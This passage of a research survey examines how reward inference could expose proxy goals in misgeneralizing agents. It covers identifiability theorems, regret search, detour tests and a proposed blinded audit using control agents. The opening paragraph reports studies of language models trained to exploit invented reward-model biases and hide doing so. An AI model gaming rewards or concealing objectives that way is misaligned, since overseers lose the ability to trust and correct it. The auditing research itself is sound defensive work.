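Other researchers have planted hidden objectives in language models but looked for them without reward inference. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to pursue objectives such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, and finds these objectives in the models' internal features. Two further studies use a model that Marks and colleagues trained to exploit 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and to hide that it does. *Split Personality Training*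 (2026) gives this model a second persona that reports the behavior, and detects it with 96% accuracy.

*Diff Mining* (2026) finds traces of the same biases by comparing the scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens before and after fine-tuning. The change in these scores is close to what reward inference estimates from pairs of texts, which is the logarithm of how much more likely training has made a text. The model with 52 biases would therefore be a convenient first test for pairwise reward inference. It would not replace the experiment with style and toxicity, because Marks and colleagues trained the biases into the model deliberately, whereas a proxy arises when the training data fit more than one goal.

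## Which behavior and which candidate rewards expose a proxy

The table compares the cases so far. An inference in the fifth column means someone computed how well candidate rewards explain the agent's behavior.

| Case | Behavior | Candidate rewards | Behavior model | Inference run? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | Invented runs, coin at the end or moved | Two or three named goals | ε-greedy, fixed error rate | Yes, by hand | Tie in training; proxy once the coin moves; neither if the class lacks the proxy |
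| Scripted gridworld | Shortest paths and random moves | One reward per cell, plus the marked goal | ε-greedy, averaged over error rates | In part; posterior over goals not reported | Separated wrong goals from capability failure |
| CliffWorld | Policies optimal for a known reward | Any reward on squares | Maximum causal entropy | Yes | False alarm: a narrower goal fit better |
| CoinRun | Trained agents, random coins, permeable wall | Coin, right, wall | None | No | Experiments pointed to "move right" |
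| Cheese, gems and keys | Trained agents, moved or surplus objects | Location, color, keys | None | No | Proxies suggested by behavior; cheese-seeking varied with distance |
| 298 maze agents | Choices between two objects | A value per object or feature | Boltzmann choice | Yes | Graded values that match no single goal |
| Language models | Text from before and after training | Neural network or linear reward | Margin or Boltzmann comparison | Yes | Roughly the training reward; no proxy planted |

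The 298 maze agents are the only trained networks here that both learned something other than their training reward and were tested with reward inference. The corridor's outcomes all came from the same policy, so they differed because of the runs and candidate rewards used.

### What a second environment adds

A new environment can help an observer by putting the agent in situations that never arose in training, such as a coin in cell 2 of the corridor. It can also change what the agent's actions lead to, which helps the observer separate the value of a step from the value of what follows it. The main theorems on identifying rewards from several environments concern this separation, and they assume that the observer already knows the agent's action probabilities in every state.

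Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a maximum causal entropy agent whose entropy bonus has weight λ. They show that its policy π in one environment is compatible with any value function v. For each v there is exactly one matching reward:

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)]

An environment with n states therefore leaves n numbers undetermined. If the same reward also produced a second policy, under different transitions or a different discount factor, the reward must belong to both families. Cao and colleagues call two environments *value-distinguishing* if the last two terms of the formula can match across the environments only when at least one of the two value functions is constant. If a single reward fits both policies, two such environments determine it up to an added constant.

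Suppose an agent stands beside a key. It can stop, for a reward of 0, or pick up the key and open a chest on the next step, which ends the run. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the log-odds of picking up the key are k + 0.9c, where k is the value of the key and c the value of the chest. An agent that values only the chest, at 1, picks up the key 71% of the time, and so does one that values only the key, at 0.9. If the chest jams half the time, the agent that values the chest picks up the key only 61% of the time, while the one that values the key stays at 71%.

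Whether two environments are different enough is a question of linear algebra. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a test that one can compute. For each action a, write the transition probabilities in the two environments as matrices T¹ₐ and T²ₐ, and form the block

[ I − γ₁T¹ₐ , I − γ₂T²ₐ ]

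The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix formed by stacking the blocks for all actions has rank 2n − 1. In 100 randomly generated pairs of environments with 18 states and five actions, the rank was always 35, as required. Two versions of a 100-state gridworld that differed only in how often moves went wrong also met this condition. Meeting it is not always enough in practice, because the recovered reward is stable only if the equations are well conditioned, as Cao and colleagues point out. Two environments that barely differ can meet the condition, but small errors in the estimated action probabilities can still cause large errors in the reward.

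No number of environments is enough to identify the reward fully if some part of the state evolves independently of the agent and the rest of the state. Rolland and colleagues have wind and market shocks in mind, but a coin that stays in place for a whole run also fits their definition. Suppose the reward gives the agent a bonus in every level with the coin in cell 2, wherever the agent goes. The bonus would never show in the agent's behavior, but this ambiguity is harmless to an auditor because the bonus changes no decision.

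An experimenter who can choose the agent's tasks needs very little data. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), the experimenter adds a known reward to each state, then offers the agent a choice between staying there forever and leaving for a reference state worth 0. If the agent stays, the state's own reward plus the added one is at least 0. Each demonstration halves the range of possible values in all states at once, so seven demonstrations locate every reward between −1 and 1 to within 0.01. This guarantee no longer holds when somebody else picks the tasks. Amin and colleagues can then only bound the number of serious mistakes made by a learner that acts on its current estimate. The bound is of order d² log(d/ε) for d unknown reward values and a tolerance of ε. If the same task keeps coming up, the learner can copy the agent's behavior without ever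 learning which rewards led to it.

### Does a trained network keep one reward?

All these theorems assume an agent that has the same underlying reward in every environment and plans correctly for each, but a trained network may do neither. It also has no input through which an experimenter could add a reward, and no setting for its discount factor. Retraining it with a different discount factor produces a different network, which may have learned a different goal.

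Changing the transitions is more practical, but the network has to detect the change and have learned what it implies. If the auditor jams the chest without any visible sign, an agent that pursues the chest will still pick up the key 71% of the time. An auditor who assumes the agent has detected the jam will solve the two equations and wrongly conclude that the key is worth 0.9 and the chest nothing. It is safer to make changes that the network learned to handle in training, such as new walls in a maze or objects in new places.

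Whether the reward stays fixed also depends on which features it can use. The weights of a finished network don't change, so a reward that can depend on everything in the image will always fit the agent's behavior in every maze. But if the layout of the maze counts as part of the state, two mazes have no states in common, and observing the agent in one gives no information about its reward in the other. The assumption of a fixed reward rules out some behavior only when the auditor restricts the reward, for example by giving cheese the same value in every maze. Langosco and colleagues' mouse, which became less likely to go for cheese far from the top right corner, seems to violate the assumption under that restriction.

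The auditor can test such a restriction. Under Cao and colleagues' theorem, there may be no reward that fits both policies. With four actions, each state contributes four equations and only two unknowns, so most pairs of policies would have no common solution. A poor joint fit means that at least one assumption is wrong, which could be the fixed reward, the behavior model or the agent's knowledge of the transitions.

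### Searching for levels by regret

An auditor who suspects that the agent learned to run right rather than get the coin can test this by moving the coin. Finding a distinguishing environment is harder without a suspected proxy, but the designers can start a search from the training reward, which they know. The *regret* of an agent in a level is the best return available there minus the return the agent gets, both measured by the training reward. A mouse that walks to an empty corner while the cheese lies elsewhere has high regret, regardless of why it went to the corner.

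*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses regret to choose levels during training. It first proves that ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly. This can happen if returns are scaled to between 0 and 1, training may stop at any policy within ε of the best average return, and the share of distinguishing levels in training is at most ε. For example, if one in a thousand levels is distinguishing, ignoring the training reward in all of them lowers the average return by at most 0.001. The same policy can lose far more in deployment, where such levels are common.

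Minimax regret training instead has an adversary pick the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and trains the agent to minimize regret on them. A second theorem guarantees that any policy within ε of the optimum on this objective is also within ε of the best return in deployment, for every mixture of the available levels. A policy that lost a lot of return by pursuing the proxy would fail in training, because the adversary would keep choosing the levels that expose it. The theorem applies even if nobody knows what the proxy is, but the training reward must be correct in the unusual levels too, and it must be possible to train on them.

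The experiments used three gridworlds modeled on Langosco and colleagues' environments. Agents trained on randomly drawn levels misgeneralized until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training levels in two of the worlds and about 1% in the third. The best regret-based method avoided misgeneralization in every world at every positive share tested, down to one level in 100,000, but it used an exact calculation of the best possible return. Without that calculation, it estimated the best return as the highest one the agent had ever achieved in the level. This estimate was poor in the keys-and-chests world, where test-like levels have few chests and the agent rarely got a high return by luck, so the method did worse there than random levels.

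Nobody in that study searched for levels with a finished agent, but an auditor could use the adversary's part of the method to do so. The estimate of the best return would then matter even more. A frozen agent that never goes to the cheese never achieves a high return, so estimating the best return from its own record would put its regret near zero in exactly the levels the auditor wants to find. The auditor would instead need a shortest-path calculation or a second agent trained on those levels.

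High regret also doesn't distinguish a wrong goal from a capability failure, because a maze that is too hard for the agent produces it too. And rival proxies can produce the same regret. In CoinRun, an agent that wants to reach the end wall and an agent that wants to move right both miss the coin, so searching by regret would not lead an auditor to make the wall permeable, which could tell the two apart.

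### Choosing levels that separate the candidates

An auditor with several candidate rewards can look for levels where they disagree. Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for an experimenter with a limited set of environments. Each step uses the environment guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of reward functions still consistent with the data, even if the agent's behavior is the least informative possible. They prove that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best strategy to eliminate nearly as much. In their tests on 10-by-10 mazes, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. With only one maze to observe, even the best combination of maze and settings left an average error above 5 in the worst square.

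*Detour tests* are a simple way to force a disagreement. The auditor arranges the level so that pursuing one goal delays or prevents reaching another, then varies the size of the delay or loss. An agent that assigns no value to an object should never go out of its way for it. A habit of breaking ties in one direction, which misled the inference in CliffWorld, wouldn't explain such detours either.

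The length of the longest detour puts a price on the object. Let the main goal be worth 1 and lie ten steps away, and let γ = 0.95. A second object, worth p, can be reached on the fifth step of a longer route that takes m extra steps in total. The detour pays if

0.95⁵p > 0.95¹⁰(1 − 0.95ᵐ)

An agent that accepts four extra steps for the object values it at more than 14% of the main goal. If the agent also refuses ten extra steps, it values the object at less than 31%. Amin and Singh illustrate the same idea with an agent that usually heads for square x but prefers square y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. With the discount factor of 0.8 from their experiments, y would have to be worth at least 0.8⁷, or 21%, of x.

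Using the length of detour an agent will accept to measure how much it values an object assumes that the agent plans well and discounts future reward as stated. A mouse that can't trace a long path will refuse a long detour however much it values the object. The auditor can check whether the mouse can follow such a path by placing the main goal at the end of an equally long and winding one, with nothing else in the maze. A neutral object on the same detour would show whether the agent is drawn to anything unusual.

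### Candidate classes that are too small or too large

Good levels don't help if the proxy isn't among the candidate rewards. The auditor therefore also needs a measure of absolute fit, which the corridor observer's posterior didn't provide. For example, the auditor can check how often the best candidate correctly predicts the agent's next move in runs that weren't used for the inference. If a flexible model predicts those moves much better, the set of candidates is probably incomplete.

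The class of candidate rewards can also be too large. If it can fit any policy, it includes a reward for whatever the agent did in each recorded state, and that reward gives no basis for predicting what the agent will do in a new state.

A neural network reward can fail in a similar but milder way. *BCIRL Learning Generalizable Reward Functions from Demonstrations* (2023) found that maximum entropy methods may learn nothing meaningful away from the demonstrations. These methods adjust the reward only where the demonstrator or the modeled agent goes, so its value elsewhere depends on how the network extrapolates. An auditor could therefore fit the recorded levels very well and still get useless predictions for a new one.

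Rewards built from a few features lie between these extremes. Rolland and colleagues prove a version of their rank test for such rewards. In their example, a 400-state model of a firm's investment decisions, observing the firm in two environments gave a rank of 552, short of the 799 needed. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, the same two environments determined all three weights exactly.

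The true reward in that example was such a sum. If an auditor models a color-seeking agent using only shape features, the procedure will still return weights. A sensible class of candidate rewards therefore includes the training reward, every feature that training failed to separate from it, and combinations of these. The auditor can look for features in high-regret levels or by giving a language model a description of the task. The auditor can then add a flexible term to the reward and check whether it improves predictions on new levels.

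### Reward or irrationality

Even with perfect data and the right candidate in the class, behavior alone doesn't determine the reward, because the agent might be bad at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent by a reward and a *planner*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. For every policy and every reward, some planner connects the two. An agent that walks right along the corridor fits all of these pairs:

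- a reward for the right end, and a planner that always picks the best action
- a penalty for the right end, and a planner that always picks the worst action
- a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does, and a planner that looks only one step ahead
- no reward at all, and a planner that produces this policy whatever the reward is

Adding environments doesn't remove the ambiguity, because each pair reproduces the full policy in all of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simpler pairs doesn't single out the sensible one either, where a pair's simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Any pair yields the policy, and a few extra lines of code turn the policy into either of the last two pairs on the list, so those two can never be much more complex than the simplest pair. Reversing the signs of both reward and planner, as in the second pair,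 also adds very little to the program's length.

They also conjecture, with qualitative arguments in support, that the sensible pair for a human is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias the person has. The argument is weaker for a small network that runs to the right, because its sensible pair may be short. But simplicity would still not favor that pair over its mirror image.

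The result is most damaging for a machine meant to serve a person's real preferences, since serving the reversed reward would be a disaster. An auditor needs only the agent's behavioral objective, and can assume by convention that the agent is competent wherever it shows skill. The first two pairs predict the same actions in every level anyway. But attributing a failure to a wrong goal rather than a lack of capability is still an assumption. The same runs may fit an agent that wants to reach the right end of the level and one that wants the coin but can't recognize it away from the wall. To tell them apart, the auditor needs a specific claim about the fault, such as what the agent can recognize, that leads to a different, testable prediction.

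Smaller errors in the behavior model also matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. They prove that any error in the assumed discount factor or the assumed transitions can put the inferred reward at a distance of about 0.5 or more from the true one.

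This can happen with potential shaping. Suppose an auditor assumes γ = 0.90 when the agent's discount factor is 0.91. The auditor takes any reward that fits and adds a potential of 1,000 to one tile. Entering the tile then adds 900 to the reward, and leaving it one step later subtracts 1,000. At 0.90, that 1,000 is discounted to 900 at the time of entry, so the two cancel and the fit is unchanged. At 0.91, entering still adds 900, but the 1,000 is discounted to 910. The reward therefore contains a hidden penalty of 10 for each visit, ten times the value of the coin.

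A continuous behavior model, such as the Boltzmann or maximum causal entropy model, also can't guarantee that we accurately infer the reward when the observed policy differs slightly from the model's prediction, because almost opposite rewards can produce almost identical policies. This can happen, for instance, if both rewards hardly affect the agent's choices, so it is less worrying for an agent that navigates skillfully. A wrong value of β doesn't matter in these theorems, because it only changes the scale of the reward.

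These are worst cases over all reward functions. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the class of rewards might avoid their results, provided that the class still contains the true reward. A class defined by a few features, for example, would exclude the potential of 1,000. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* mentions that the behavior model itself could be improved by adding detail by hand or by learning it from data. Learning it from data is easier with trained agents than with people, because an auditor can train agents on known goals, observe their errors, and use those errors to model the agent under test.

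### Is the inference redundant?

One objection is that the auditor can see the failure before inferring a reward. Training runs can't expose the proxy, so the auditor needs environments that distinguish it from the intended reward. But in such an environment, the agent runs past the coin and its score drops.

Reward inference isn't needed to detect failure. A low score in a level that the agent has the skills to solve is enough to stop a deployment, and Langosco and colleagues found all their examples without inferring rewards. But a score doesn't identify what the agent is pursuing, so it gives little guidance about how the agent will behave in untested levels. An inferred reward could identify the proxy and predict that behavior.

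Rolland and colleagues work out when such predictions are justified. Two observed environments *generalize* to a third if every reward that fits the behavior in the first two leads to the right policy in the third. Another rank condition tests for this, and it holds when observing the agent in the third environment would reveal nothing more about its reward. The reward need not be identifiable. In a 400-state gridworld with wind that pushed the agent around, behavior in four environments with different wind patterns did not identify the reward but was enough to predict the optimal policy under other wind patterns.

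The condition also shows where the reply to the objection no longer holds. An agent's behavior on random-coin levels in CoinRun doesn't predict whether it would stop at a permeable wall or continue through it. A posterior that reflects this uncertainty could direct the auditor to test the agent on levels with such a wall, which would reveal whether it wants to reach the wall.

Another method, which takes less computation, is to train a network to imitate the agent's moves and use it to predict behavior in new levels without inferring a goal. For an agent that runs right everywhere, imitation might predict just as well as an inferred reward. The inferred reward should predict better when the same goal requires different moves, as when new walls force the mouse to take an unfamiliar route to its corner, but this needs to be tested.

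### An audit with known agents as controls

None of the studies in the table tested this reply on a misgeneralizing agent with held-out kinds of environment. The procedure below would do so, using CoinRun as an example.

1. **Train the controls.** Train some agents to seek the coin, some to move right and some to touch the end wall, each in levels that separate the three goals. Stop others early, so that they are incompetent. Use several random seeds for each. Because controls may learn proxies of their own, add a few programs that plan exact routes to a chosen goal.
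2. **Fix the method.** Choose the candidate rewards, the prior and the behavior model using the controls alone, before looking at the agent under test.
3. **Divide the levels by kind.** Use training levels, random-coin levels and permeable walls for the inference. Hold out levels of a different kind, such as mirrored ones or ones where the only way to the right end first leads left. Randomly splitting levels of one kind would test much less.
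4. **Infer blindly.** Run the inference on all agents without telling the analyst which is which. Repeat it with training levels only, where it should report that the goals tie.
5. **Record the predictions.** For each agent and each held-out level, write down the probability of each outcome, such as reaching the coin or passing it, before running the agent.
6. **Compare.** Score the predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Score the training reward and an imitation network in the same way.

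The logarithmic score rewards an analyst who reports that two goals are still equally likely, and heavily penalizes confidence in the wrong one. The controls help interpret the result. If the inference confuses coin-seekers with right-movers, its result for the agent under test deserves little trust. If it attributes a proxy to a correctly trained coin-seeker, it has produced a false alarm like the one in CliffWorld. If it assigns clear goals to the agents that stopped training early, it can't distinguish a wrong goal from a capability failure.

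Suppose the inference passes these checks, and the inferred reward and the imitation network are each used to predict the outcome of 100 held-out levels. On 20 levels, only one of the two is correct. If the inferred reward is right on 15 of those and the imitation network on five, that would be fair evidence that inference adds information beyond the low score, since two equally accurate predictors would split at least that unevenly about 4% of the time. If the split is even, the inferred reward might still provide a useful name for the proxy, but the auditor could have predicted the agent's behavior just as well with the imitation network.
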